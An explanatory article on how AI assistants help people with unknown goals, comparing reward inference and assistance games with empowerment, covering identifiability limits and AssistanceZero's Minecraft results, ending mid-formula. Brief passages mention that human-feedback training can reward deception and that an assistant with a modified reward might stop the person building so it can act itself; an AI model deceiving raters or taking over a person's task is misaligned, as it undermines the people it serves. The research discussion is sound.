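# Helping people without inferring their rewards, and what it costs in high-dimensional tasks

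## What are the two ways to help someone whose goal is unknown?

In artificial intelligence and robotics research, an assistant is a robot or program that acts alongside a person to help them. The person's goal is usually unknown to it, and researchers have developed two main ways for it to help anyway. It can estimate the goal from the person's behaviour and then work towards it, or it can skip the estimate and increase the person's control over what happens next.

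Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE* (short for "Assistance via Empowerment"), picture a person trying to get down a hallway that heavy objects block. A robot could pick her up and carry her, which leaves her passive, or it could move the objects so that she walks through on her own. They allow that either may be right, depending on the context. Now add a detail to their example: the hallway leads to a kitchen on the left and an office on the right. To carry her, the robot has to settle on a room, and a wrong guess puts her in the wrong one. To clear the path, it only has to know which boxes are stopping her. (Even then it had better not stack them against the office door.)

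### The hallway as a decision problem

Both approaches describe the hallway in terms of states, actions and policies. A state is a complete description of the situation at one moment, giving the positions of the person, the robot and each box. An action is anything the person or the robot can do next, such as taking a step, pushing a box or waiting. The current state and both their actions determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The person and the robot each have one, even if the person could never write hers down.

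A reward function is a numerical score that represents what the person wants. If she wants to get to the kitchen, it might give 1 when she first arrives and 0 at all other times. A goal is the special case in which reaching certain states earns the reward. Reward functions can also express subtler preferences, such as a penalty for being lifted off her feet. With that penalty, a robot that knows her reward perfectly will clear the path and let her walk, so a robot that guesses her destination doesn't have to carry her there.

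Discounting makes earlier rewards count for more. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, a reward that arrives t steps from now counts for γᵗ times its full value. With γ = 0.9, a kitchen four steps away is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.66, of its full value. If the boxes force her to take a ten-step route instead, that falls to about 0.35. Moving the boxes out of the way therefore nearly doubles the value of her situation without changing what she wants.

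### From behaviour back to reward

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and searches for a policy that earns high reward. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour, as defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000).

"Optimal" is asking a lot of somebody walking down a hallway. People dawdle and take wrong turnings, so much of the later work assumes a person who is only approximately right, or Boltzmann-rational. She chooses better actions with exponentially higher probability. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write her policy as

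π(a | s; θ) ∝ exp(β · Q(s, a; θ))

Here θ is what she wants, and Q is the discounted reward she can expect if she takes action a in state s and then acts as well as she can. β sets how strongly she favours better actions, from choosing at random when β = 0 to always choosing the best action as β approaches infinity.

If she is one step to the right of the kitchen door, her goal is the kitchen, and γ is still 0.9, then stepping left gets her there at once, for a value of 0.9. If she steps right, she needs two more steps to get back, three in all, for a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. Under the formula, she steps left 54% of the time when β = 1, which is nearly random, 85% when β = 10, and 99% when β = 30.

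Any such link between what a person wants and how she acts is a human model, and an observer can use it to infer what she wants from what she does. Suppose the office door is one step to her right, and the robot initially assigns the two rooms equal probability and assumes β = 10. She steps left. Someone heading for the kitchen does that 85% of the time and someone heading for the office 15%, so by Bayes' rule the robot now assigns the kitchen a probability of 85%. Updating a probability distribution over candidate goals as the person acts is called goal inference.

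*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) identifies two flaws in having an assistant infer a person's reward, adopt it as its own, and act on it. The first is that a robot that watches someone in the morning will learn that coffee is rewarding and want coffee for itself. This is easy to fix by making the robot's objective to maximize the person's reward rather than copy her tastes. The second, more fundamental flaw is that inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) treats the person as if she were acting alone and efficiently, but making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach a robot to make it. A good teacher slows down, explains, and shows where the spare beans are.

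Their proposal is a two-player model that researchers now mostly call an assistance game. At the start, nature draws an initial state and a reward parameter θ from a distribution that both players know. The person sees θ. The robot does not. At each step t the person takes an action aₜᴴ, the robot takes an action aₜᴿ, and both receive the same reward R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ). Each can see what the other did. The aim is a pair of policies that together maximise the expected discounted sum

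J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ) ]

In the hallway example, θ has only two possible values, kitchen and office. Because the robot and the person share a reward, the robot benefits from learning θ and the person benefits from revealing it, even though the objective doesn't explicitly reward teaching or learning.

A toy problem from the same paper shows the difference this makes. A person and a robot make office supplies, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the weight she puts on paperclips, so p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. She goes first and can make two items. The robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose her θ is 0.52, a slight preference for paperclips. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot running IRL would learn from the two paperclips only that θ is above one half. If it began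 with all values of θ equally likely, it would make 90 paperclips because they have the highest expected value, and they would be worth 46.8 to her. If she made one of each instead, the robot would infer that she was indifferent and make 50 of each, worth 50 to her, so she would lose 0.04 on her own items but gain 3.2 on the robot's.

### Measuring influence in bits

The other approach needs a number for how much control somebody has, and it takes that number from information theory. The entropy of an uncertain quantity X is the average surprise at learning its value:

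H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, and a two-headed coin has none. Conditional entropy, H(X | Y), is the uncertainty about X that remains on average once Y is known. Mutual information is the drop from one to the other. For a person's action A and the state S that follows, it is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

Give the person in the hallway two actions, left for the kitchen and right for the office, and vary the circumstances.

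| Circumstances | Entropy of where she ends up | Entropy left once her action is known | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes block both sides, so she stays put | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clear path; she picks each side half the time | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Same, but one time in ten she slips and ends up on the other side | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| The robot carries her to a room it picks by coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |
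| Clear path; she goes left nine times in ten | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 |

The coin-tossing robot shows why the conditional entropy is subtracted. Her destination varies as much as it does on the clear path, but none of the variation comes from her. A robot that correctly guesses "kitchen" and carries her there whatever she does would also score 0, since her action doesn't affect where she ends up. This case already contains a fair amount of the disagreement between the two approaches, because she gets exactly what she wanted but has no influence over it.

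In the bottom row of the table, the path is as clear as before, but the score has fallen by half because she nearly always goes the same way. We can measure how many bits her actions carry under the policy she actually follows, or the most they could carry under any policy. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) calls the first effective empowerment and the second potential empowerment. "Empowerment" on its own normally means the potential kind, which is 1 bit on the clear path even if she nearly always goes the same way. When every action has a certain outcome, potential empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states she can reach, as Salge, Glackin and Polani show in *Empowerment* (2013). Four open rooms give 2 bits, and eight give 3.

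Mutual information is also symmetric, so I(A; S) measures both how much we can learn about the outcome from her action and how much we can learn about her action from the outcome. If we replace the state with her hidden goal, it measures how much information her action provides for goal inference. The first step of the Boltzmann-rational walker with β = 10 provides about 0.38 bits of the 1 bit needed to tell whether her goal is the kitchen or the office.

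### Three meanings of "high-dimensional"

Writers on both sides say that helping is hard in high-dimensional settings, but they don't all mean the same thing by "high-dimensional". The word can mean that any of at least three things is numerous. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) uses it both for settings in which a person's intentions are hard to infer and for a video-game kitchen that the assistant sees as images.

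With two rooms there are two candidate goals, but a person building a house out of blocks could have any of an enormous number of houses in mind. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a Minecraft building task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, where earlier work on assistance games had fewer than 20. Having more candidates makes inference harder, because the assistant has to spread its belief over all of them and choose actions that are sensible given that spread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that an assistance game can be recast as a planning problem for a single decision-maker, in which the number of hidden states is the number of world states multiplied by the number of possible values of θ. The number of possible goals adds no computation for an assistant that maximises empowerment, because no goal appears in the formula.

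Both approaches become hard to compute when there are many states or the states are images. A floor plan of the hallway has a manageable number of arrangements, but a camera image of it, even one of only 100 by 100 black-or-white pixels, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible values. Mutual information depends on the probabilities of future states, which no one can tabulate over so many images. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), who favour the control approach, accept in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* that mutual information is hard to compute in such environments and over long horizons. Inference requires a lot of computation too, because the Boltzmann formula needs a Q-value for each candidate goal in whatever state the person is in.

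Finally, a person may be able to influence many things she mostly doesn't care about. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, point out that people care whether a room is clean, not where each particle of dust lies. Measuring control in bits ignores this difference, so an assistant can score well by giving someone control over the dust. This is mainly a problem for assistants that try to increase a person's control. An assistant that uses a list of candidate rewards can ignore the dust if none of those rewards depends on it. But the more there is in the world to care about, the more easily its designer can leave out what this person cares about.

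### What each side claims

Proponents of inference think the assistant should maximise the person's own reward and stay uncertain about what that reward is until she gives it reason to be more certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues want a robot whose payoff is exactly the human's actual reward. Laidlaw and colleagues contrast this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training assistants on people's ratings of their output. Raters can be fooled, so that method can reward deception. In an assistance game, the assistant's score depends on the hidden reward itself, so it gains nothing by deceiving the person and can do better by asking what she wants. Proponents also dispute that inference takes control away from people. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a class of games in which a goal-inferring robot is "maximally empowering", meaning that the person can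 convey and achieve any of her possible goals whatever the robot believed at first. Two papers from 2026 extend this work. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* adapts the game to language-model assistants, with the user's intent expressed in ordinary language. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for playing the game repeatedly.

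Researchers who want the assistant to increase a person's control start from the idea that being able to do things is valuable even before one knows what one will want to do. Salge and colleagues ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew, and expect even somebody with no bottle to open to say yes. Du and colleagues apply this idea to helping others: an assistant that makes the environment more responsive to a person makes it easier for her to reach whichever goal she has, while she remains the one who acts. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* adds that the method requires little of the designer, who must be able to say what the person's actions are but need not assume that she is optimising anything. Ellis and colleagues, who work on programming assistants, add that the assistant should write the predictable code, then stop and leave the next real decision to the programmer.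 They class the approach as a special case of the assistance game in which empowerment replaces the person's reward. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, are also reluctant to infer goals, because people's goals change and their behaviour does not fully reveal them. But they object that empowerment is a purely information-theoretic measure with no clear interpretation in terms of reaching goals. They would instead measure how well a person could attain each of a wide range of possible goals, and their working hypothesis is that an AI system can be both useful and safe without forming beliefs about anyone's actual goals.

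## Why is it hard to work out what a person wants from what they do?

With a short and correct list of goals, it isn't hard. Take the hallway again, with the kitchen on the left and the office on the right, and suppose that the person steps towards her goal with probability 0.8 and away from it with probability 0.2. The robot starts by giving the two rooms equal probability. A step to the left is four times as likely if she wants the kitchen as if she wants the office, so each one multiplies the odds on the kitchen by four. After three steps to the left the odds are

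4 × 4 × 4 = 64 to 1

which is a probability of 64/65, or 98.5%. It was 80% after one step and 94% after two.

Now suppose she is heading for a stairwell further along the hallway, past the kitchen, and the robot's programmer forgot to include it as a possible goal. She takes the same three steps, so the robot does the same calculation and again gives the kitchen a probability of 98.5%. Bayes' rule only compares the candidate goals with each other. If each step had been very improbable under both goals, with likelihoods of 0.04 and 0.01, say, the odds would have moved just as far.

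The obvious fix is to add a candidate called "something else", under which she steps left or right at random. If it starts at 10% and the two rooms split the rest equally, the robot still puts 93% on the kitchen after three steps, which is reasonable because those steps fit the kitchen. Once she walks past the kitchen door, every further step counts against the kitchen, but "something else" becomes the most likely explanation only after four of them. Even then the robot has learned only that its list is wrong, which is a good reason to stop stacking boxes, but it still doesn't know where she is going. In a block-moving simulation by Du and colleagues, leaving the true goal off a list of two cut the person's success rate from 100% to 92% or 55%, depending on where she started.

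### Different rewards, same behaviour

Many reward functions predict exactly the same behaviour, so even a designer who considers every possible one may still be unable to tell which the person has. Ng and Russell acknowledged this in the paper that defined inverse reinforcement learning. For example, a reward that is the same everywhere makes every action optimal, so it fits whatever the person does. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) restates the general point that, in a fixed environment, infinitely many reward functions may be consistent with one policy.

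Somebody who makes mistakes gives more away than somebody who never does, because the frequency of her second-best action shows how close it came to being the best. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much ambiguity remains. The person in their model maximises her reward plus a bonus, with weight λ, for keeping her actions random, which leads to a formula much like the Boltzmann one. They give the observer everything except the reward: her full policy π, the transition probabilities T, the discount factor γ and λ itself. Now pick any function v that assigns a number to each state. The reward

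f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the policy π, and v(s) turns out to be the value of being in state s. To see why, recall that she weighs the immediate reward of an action together with the discounted value of where it leads. Adding γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′) to f cancels the last term. What remains is λ log π(a | s) plus v(s), and v(s) is the same for every action in that state, so it can't affect her choice.

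A hallway with 50 states and 4 actions has 200 rewards to find. The four action probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the person's policy gives only three independent numbers per state, or 150 in all. That leaves 50 unknowns, one v for each state, no matter how long anyone watches.

A person's behaviour doesn't distinguish a reward now from better prospects later. Suppose she can walk from her desk to the kitchen in one step, or go by way of the printer in two. A simple reward function gives her 1 for reaching the kitchen. An odder one gives her the same 1, plus 9 for reaching the printer and minus 10 for leaving it.

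| Reward function | Discount factor | Value of going straight to the kitchen | Value of going via the printer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| With printer terms | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Plain | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| With printer terms | 0.8 | 0.80 | 1.44 |

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the printer terms cancel, so watching her can't reveal whether her reward includes them. Cao and colleagues relate this to a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell on reward shaping. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ leaves the optimal policies unchanged. In the table, Φ is 10 at the printer and 0 elsewhere.

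### What happens when the assistant arrives

A robot that learned the strange reward would still send her straight to the kitchen if it discounted at 0.9, so the ambiguity may not matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that, within limits, it doesn't. If she is Boltzmann-rational, all the rewards that fit her behaviour rank the policies in that environment in the same order, so the robot can use any of them there.

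A person who always acts optimally reveals less about what she wants than one who sometimes doesn't. Her behaviour shows which policies are best, but almost never how the others rank. If something such as a locked door blocked the best policy, an assistant would have to guess her second choice.

Both guarantees hold only in the environment where the observer watched her, and an assistant's job is to change that environment. The last row of the table shows that a small change can then break them. If the robot plans with a discount factor of 0.8, it takes her to the printer. If the printer terms are 900 and 1,000 instead of 9 and 10, a discount factor of 0.899 is enough to produce the same result.

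Changes in how actions work cause the same problem. Skalse and Abate imagine a slippery floor, on which a step to the right lands straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, and another gives −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal one. On the slippery floor, a step to the right averages 1 under both. If moves to the left get the same rewards with the signs reversed, nothing the person does there would show which reward function she has. But if a helpful robot dries the floor, so that she always moves straight, she should go right under the first and left under the second.

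They prove that this holds in general. If the new transition probabilities differ from the old ones at all, even in a single state, then there are two reward functions that fit her behaviour equally well but rank policies in opposite orders in the new environment.

We can't tell from a person's past behavior how they feel about a new action. If nobody has ever carried a woman down a hallway, her feelings about being carried there have never affected the steps she took. A reward of 5 for being carried fits the record of her steps as well as a penalty of 5.

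One way to reduce the ambiguity is to allow fewer reward functions. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, the slippery-floor trick no longer works, because it needs a reward that varies with where she lands. If exactly one event earns a reward, as with a simple goal, the printer trick doesn't work either. This may be why inferring a goal from a list of rooms seems to work so much better than inferring rewards in general. But Skalse and Abate point out that the restricted set has to contain the true reward, and the forgotten stairwell shows how it might not.

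A robot can learn more about what a person wants by watching her in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that the same person's behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines her reward up to a constant. This favours assistance games, in which the robot keeps learning while it helps. Each time it tries something new, it changes the environment a little and sees how she responds. But it has to try the new thing, or ask her about it, before it can learn from her response.

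### Telling a preference from a mistake

All of this assumed that the robot knew how the person turns what she wants into what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, which is the procedure that turns the reward into a policy, however well or badly. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

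If we assume nothing about how a person plans, any reward function could explain her behaviour, because some planner would always turn it into the same actions. The extreme explanations are implausible. She might want nothing and simply act this way. She might always choose the largest immediate reward, and be rewarded for doing exactly what she does. Or she might always choose the smallest, and be punished for doing exactly what she does. But even a plausible explanation predicts the same behaviour as its opposite, in which both the reward and the planner are reversed. A woman who likes coffee and walks competently to the kitchen behaves just like one who hates coffee and is reliably wrong about how to avoid it. Watching them in more environments doesn't help, because they behave identically in all of them.

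Scientists usually deal with this sort of thing by preferring the simpler explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes the explanation out, and find that it points the wrong way. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so the complexity of the behaviour itself is roughly a minimum. The three silly explanations are close to that minimum. A realistic account of her tastes and biases is longer, and its mirror image costs only a couple of minus signs more. (The argument is partly informal, since program length depends on the programming language, and they have to assume a reasonable one.)

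A robot that assumes nothing about the planner could do badly. A policy's regret is how far its result falls short of the best possible one. Whatever policy the robot follows, there is a reward function under which its regret is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any reward function.

This problem is easier if we can make some assumptions about people. People constantly judge one another's mistakes and often agree, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as evidence that humans share assumptions about what counts as a mistake. They call these assumptions normative and argue that no amount of observation can supply them. A designer has to put them in by hand, and may get them wrong.

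### How wrong can the human model be?

A wrong model of a person's irrationality can impair reward inference more than the irrationality itself. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a person's bias with inference that always assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 10, on randomly generated decision problems and in a simulated driving task. The wrong assumption impaired inference far more than any difference between biases did. Some biases even made the reward easier to infer when the robot had the correct model of them.

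One of its examples is a person who looks at most four steps ahead. A snack is two steps to her left, and a lunch worth ten times as much to her is eight steps to her right. She goes for the snack because lunch is too far away for her to consider. A robot that assumes she considers both, with a discount factor of 0.9, will calculate that the snack is the better choice only if lunch is worth less than 1.9 snacks. It will therefore infer that she values lunch at less than a fifth of what she really does.

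No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove a discouraging theorem and an encouraging one in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. The discouraging theorem covers tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model and any set of recorded actions, there is a possible person whose behaviour is as close to the model as one likes, whose most likely actions are the recorded ones, and whose true reward is still far from the inferred one. The error, measured as squared distance, is more than half the largest possible. The proof constructs this person by adjusting their behaviour only at the recorded actions, and Hong and colleagues reasonably doubt that anyone like that exists.

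For the encouraging theorem they assume that the person's behaviour responds smoothly to her reward (strong log-concavity, in technical terms). Roughly, if raising the value of chocolate makes her less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further never makes her more likely to. Then

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between her and the model

where c measures how strongly the smoothness condition holds, and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Improving the human model therefore tightens the limit on the reward error. The condition isn't universal, and they give a simple navigation problem that breaks it.

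They also bound the divergence for particular biases, but these bounds are less reassuring. If the person has wrong beliefs about how her actions work, the divergence is at most 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) / (1 − γ)² times the error in her beliefs. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and γ = 0.9, that is 800 times the error. An error of 0.01 therefore allows a divergence of 8, while the divergence between someone who always does the same thing and someone who picks among four actions at random is only 1.4. The bound is of little use unless the error is far below one per cent.

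Hong and colleagues got better results in their experiments than the bound suggests. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person chose between a nearby reward of 1 and a more distant goal whose value the robot had to infer, with lava to avoid and a 30% chance of moving in an unintended direction. The researchers made her overconfident about her control in some runs and short-sighted in others. The error in the inferred value grew no faster than the divergence between the assumed model and her behaviour. They then recorded 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers shifted the assumed model from a near-perfect pilot towards the imitation, the inferred position of the pad became more accurate. This is good evidence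 for a narrow case. The robot had to infer only a single number, one policy represented all ten players, and the model improved by moving directly towards the truth, which rarely happens in real modelling.

Skalse and Abate's results are much more pessimistic. They prove that if the robot only needs to find the best policy, the Boltzmann model works for anyone whose most likely action in every state is the best one. Our short-sighted snacker doesn't meet this condition, because her most likely first step isn't the best one. If the robot needs the full ranking of policies, the model tolerates a wrong value of β but no other error. A model that assumes people act optimally tolerates no errors at all. And if the robot is even slightly wrong about the snacker's discount factor or the transition probabilities behind her choices, the distance between the inferred reward and the true one, on the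 scale from 0 to 1, has no guaranteed upper bound below 0.5.

Hong and colleagues prove a bound for errors in discounting and in beliefs about the environment, while Skalse and Abate prove that none exists. Both results can be true, mainly because the two teams allow different rewards. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one reward, which excludes alternatives like the printer terms from the start. Skalse and Abate allow every reward function and ask for a guarantee that covers the worst of them. They also object that Hong and colleagues measure error as the plain distance between two lists of reward parameters, which can be small even when the rewards lead to opposite behaviour. If a designer can write down a narrow family of rewards and be confident that the person's is among them, better human models should lead to better inference. We can't expect this when the person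 might want almost anything, which is the case that makes inference hard.

### Wants that change, or that the person doesn't know

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* briefly mentions two further difficulties, that people may not know their own goals and that their preferences may change. Changing preferences are easier to model. Suppose the person in the hallway has taken twenty steps to the left and then decides on the office. Under the update at the start of this section, she has to take twenty steps to the right just to bring the robot back to even odds. A robot that allows a 5% chance of a change of mind at each step adjusts much faster. Its confidence that she is heading left never rises above about 98.3%, and it drops below half after she takes two steps to the right. But the robot also switches its guess if she merely stumbles twice in that direction. The 5% is another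 assumption about people that the designer has to supply.

A deeper problem for the assistance game is that a person may not have worked out her preferences yet, while the game assumes she knows them, as θ, from the start. If she doesn't know whether she would like the new office, her behaviour can reveal only her current guess. Hong and colleagues come closest to testing this, with simulated Lunar Lander pilots who are still learning how to land, but those pilots already know where they want to land.

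Heitzig and Potham object that assistance games require a true utility function (in effect, a reward function) that exists and is identifiable. They have a point about existence when people are still making up their minds, but the claim about identifiability seems too strong. An assistant in such a game maximises expected reward given what it believes, which it can do without settling on one value of the reward parameter θ. If two values fit equally well, it can look for an action that does reasonably well under both. The game still makes sense, though the assistant will help less well than if it knew θ.

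### How much can a few actions reveal?

Suppose now that everything goes right: the list is complete, the human model is exact and her wants stay put. There is still a limit to how much her actions can tell anyone. If she chooses among A possible actions T times, there are A^T possible sequences, so the sequence carries at most

T × log₂ A bits

The more goals a person could have, the more of their choices a robot must observe to identify the right one. Suppose a person's goal consists of 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each equally likely to go either way. Identifying it takes 1,000 bits of information. Lunar Lander offers six actions, and a six-way choice carries at most log₂ 6, or about 2.58 bits, so the robot would need to observe at least 387 choices. The Minecraft building task has more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals and would require at least 515 six-way choices if all the goals were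 equally likely.

Real behaviour conveys much less information than the limit, which assumes that she uses all six actions equally often and that each one is a perfectly clear signal. If she behaves like the walker at the start of this section, whose steps split 80 to 20, each step carries at most 0.28 bits. Working out the thousand features would then take about 3,600 steps.

However, what people want is seldom a thousand independent yes-or-no choices. Someone building a house, for example, wants the walls to meet. If ordinary knowledge about houses leaves only 50 bits of uncertainty, 20 six-way choices could in principle be enough. Useful help may also need much less than full knowledge, since a robot that is sure about the walls can start on them before it knows about the roof. The person can also talk, and ten words from a vocabulary of 10,000 could carry up to 133 bits, as much as 51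 moves in the game. The bound is a serious obstacle for a robot that silently watches someone with unusual tastes, but much less of one for a robot that starts with good expectations and can ask questions.

### Large state spaces

A large number of states makes it hard to infer what a person wants, even when those wants are simple. In *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) study how to recover the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes an expert's behaviour optimal. Returning the whole set makes the ambiguity explicit, because the algorithm doesn't have to choose one function. Lazzati and colleagues ask how many observations it takes to get the set approximately right with high probability.

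Reinforcement learning often handles large state spaces by describing each state and action with a modest number of features, d. In a linear Markov decision process, both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear combinations of these features, so what an algorithm learns in one state carries over to others. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, even with this structure, the number of observations of the expert needed to estimate the feasible set grows at least in proportion to the number of states. This is true even if the expert always takes the same action in a given state and the algorithm can query her action in any state. The camera image of the hallway has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so no algorithm could ever collect enough observations.

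The obstacle is learning the expert's policy. Lazzati and colleagues show that if the algorithm already knows this policy, the number of episodes it needs to explore the environment no longer depends on the number of states, only on d, the episode length H and the required accuracy. But a robot that has just met someone doesn't know what she would do in every situation.

Their way round this is to change the task. Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, doesn't try to recover the whole set. It takes a proposed reward function and classifies it by how compatible it is with the expert's demonstrations. In linear problems the number of samples it needs doesn't depend on the number of states. Without the linear structure, they prove that any algorithm for this task needs a number of episodes that grows at least in proportion to

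(H³ × S × A / ε²) × (S + log(1/δ))

where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. When S is large, doubling it quadruples the requirement. CATY-IRL matches this rate up to logarithmic factors, so no cleverer method could do much better in the worst case.

The change of task has a drawback for an assistant, because something else must now propose the rewards. If nobody proposes the stairwell, CATY-IRL will never test it. The theory also assumes that the expert acts optimally, and Skalse and Abate found that this assumption tolerates no error.

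Hong and colleagues explain that practitioners with large state spaces mostly prefer methods that find the single reward function under which the observed behaviour is most likely, because these scale better than Bayesian methods, which keep a probability for every candidate. A robot using one of these methods has one best guess and no record of how many other rewards fitted nearly as well, so it can't tell when it should ask the person.

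## Can inferring the goal still work when there are very many possible goals?

An assistant can be almost certain to get some part of a person's goal wrong and still get most of it right. Suppose someone is building a house out of 300 blocks, and the assistant has a 90% chance of guessing each block correctly, independently of the others. The chance that it guesses the whole house correctly is 0.9³⁰⁰, or about 2 in 100 trillion. But if each correct block scores 1 and each wrong one scores −1, the average score from building by its best guesses would still be 270 − 30 = 240.

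The assistant can do even better if it keeps a belief over goals instead of a single best guess. The main argument for doing so is that it can build the parts it is sure about and leave the others until the person has shown what she wants. Similarly, the robot in the hallway can move the boxes that block the way to both rooms while it is still unsure which one she is heading for.

According to Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah and colleagues, 2020) showed that an assistant of this kind can satisfy people's preferences better than traditional reward learning does. The assistant still has to decide when to help. In *MindZero* (2026), a helper watches a person and has to work out which two colours of block that person wants to put together. If the helper waits until it is certain, there is little left to help with, but helping towards the wrong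 pair can carry a large penalty.

### Building a house from a hidden plan

The best evidence that inferring the goal can work with an enormous number of possible goals comes from Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft experiments. A person and an assistant build a house together in a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each holding one of ten block types, including air. Both can move, place a block, break a block or do nothing. Placing a block means choosing a position and a block type, so there are more than 20,000 possible actions, though only a few are valid at any moment. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The plans come from an earlier study in which participants built whatever house they liked, and training and testing used separate houses.

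Let d(s, θ) be the smallest number of placements and removals that would turn the current state s into the plan θ. The reward that both players receive for a step from s to s′ is

R = d(s, θ) − d(s′, θ)

so a correct placement or removal earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. (The paper prints the two terms the other way round, but its text makes the intended sign clear.)

To train an assistant for this game, the researchers first fix a model of how the person behaves. The game then becomes a planning problem for the assistant alone, a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the person's plan is hidden and her actions give evidence about it. Nobody can solve a POMDP of this size exactly, so the methods that follow are approximate.

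### Why trial and error failed

Laidlaw and colleagues first tried proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular reinforcement learning method that makes an action more likely when it is followed by higher rewards than expected. An agent trained with PPO easily learned to build a house when it could see the plan. When the plan was hidden, an assistant with a memory of earlier steps built 0% of the house. Of the 21 variants the researchers tried, the best built 7.2%, and the worst did so much damage that its contribution was −14.4%.

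They blame the noise in the reward, which depends partly on the person's actions. The assistant barely controls those actions, and even a sensible guess about a hidden plan will sometimes earn −1. Most placements are wrong early in training. If, for example, one in three is right, a placement earns −1/3 on average and doing nothing earns 0, so the assistant most readily learns to build nothing.

To reach even 7.2%, they had to reward the assistant only for the blocks it placed. They warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building so that it can place the blocks itself. A goal-inferring assistant that shares the person's reward has no reason to take over from them, but a small change to that reward, made for convenience, can give it one.

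### Separating prediction from action

Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, learns to predict the plan and uses the prediction to choose its actions. It extends AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by combining a neural network with a search through possible future moves. AlphaZero's search requires the next state and the reward for each move. In the building game, the next state depends on the person's action and the reward depends on the plan, both of which are unknown to the assistant. AssistanceZero therefore uses a network that takes the history h of states and actions as input and has four outputs, called heads.

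| Head | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which action the assistant should take | The actions that the search favoured |
| Value | The total future reward | The rewards that actually followed |
| Reward parameters | The block type at each position in the plan | The true plan |
| Human action | What the person will do next | What the simulated person did |

Before each action, the program simulates possible futures, a method known as Monte Carlo tree search. At each point in a simulation it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

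Q(h, a) + c · π(a | h) · √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q(h, a) is the average result of earlier simulations that tried a, rescaled to between 0 and 1. π(a | h) is the policy head's probability for a, N(h) is the number of earlier simulations that chose an action at this point, N(h, a) is the number that chose a, and c sets how much the search explores. Suppose c = 1 and there have been 16 simulations. Ten tried finishing the wall, with an average result of 0.6 and a policy probability of 0.5, so its score is 0.6 + 0.5 × 4/11, or about 0.78. Three tried starting the roof, with an average of 0.5 and a probability of 0.3, so its score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 4/4, or 0.80. The search tries the roof next because it has explored the roof less.

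The program then draws an action for the person from the human-action head and estimates the reward by averaging over plans:

R̂ = Σ R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) · p̂(θ | h′)

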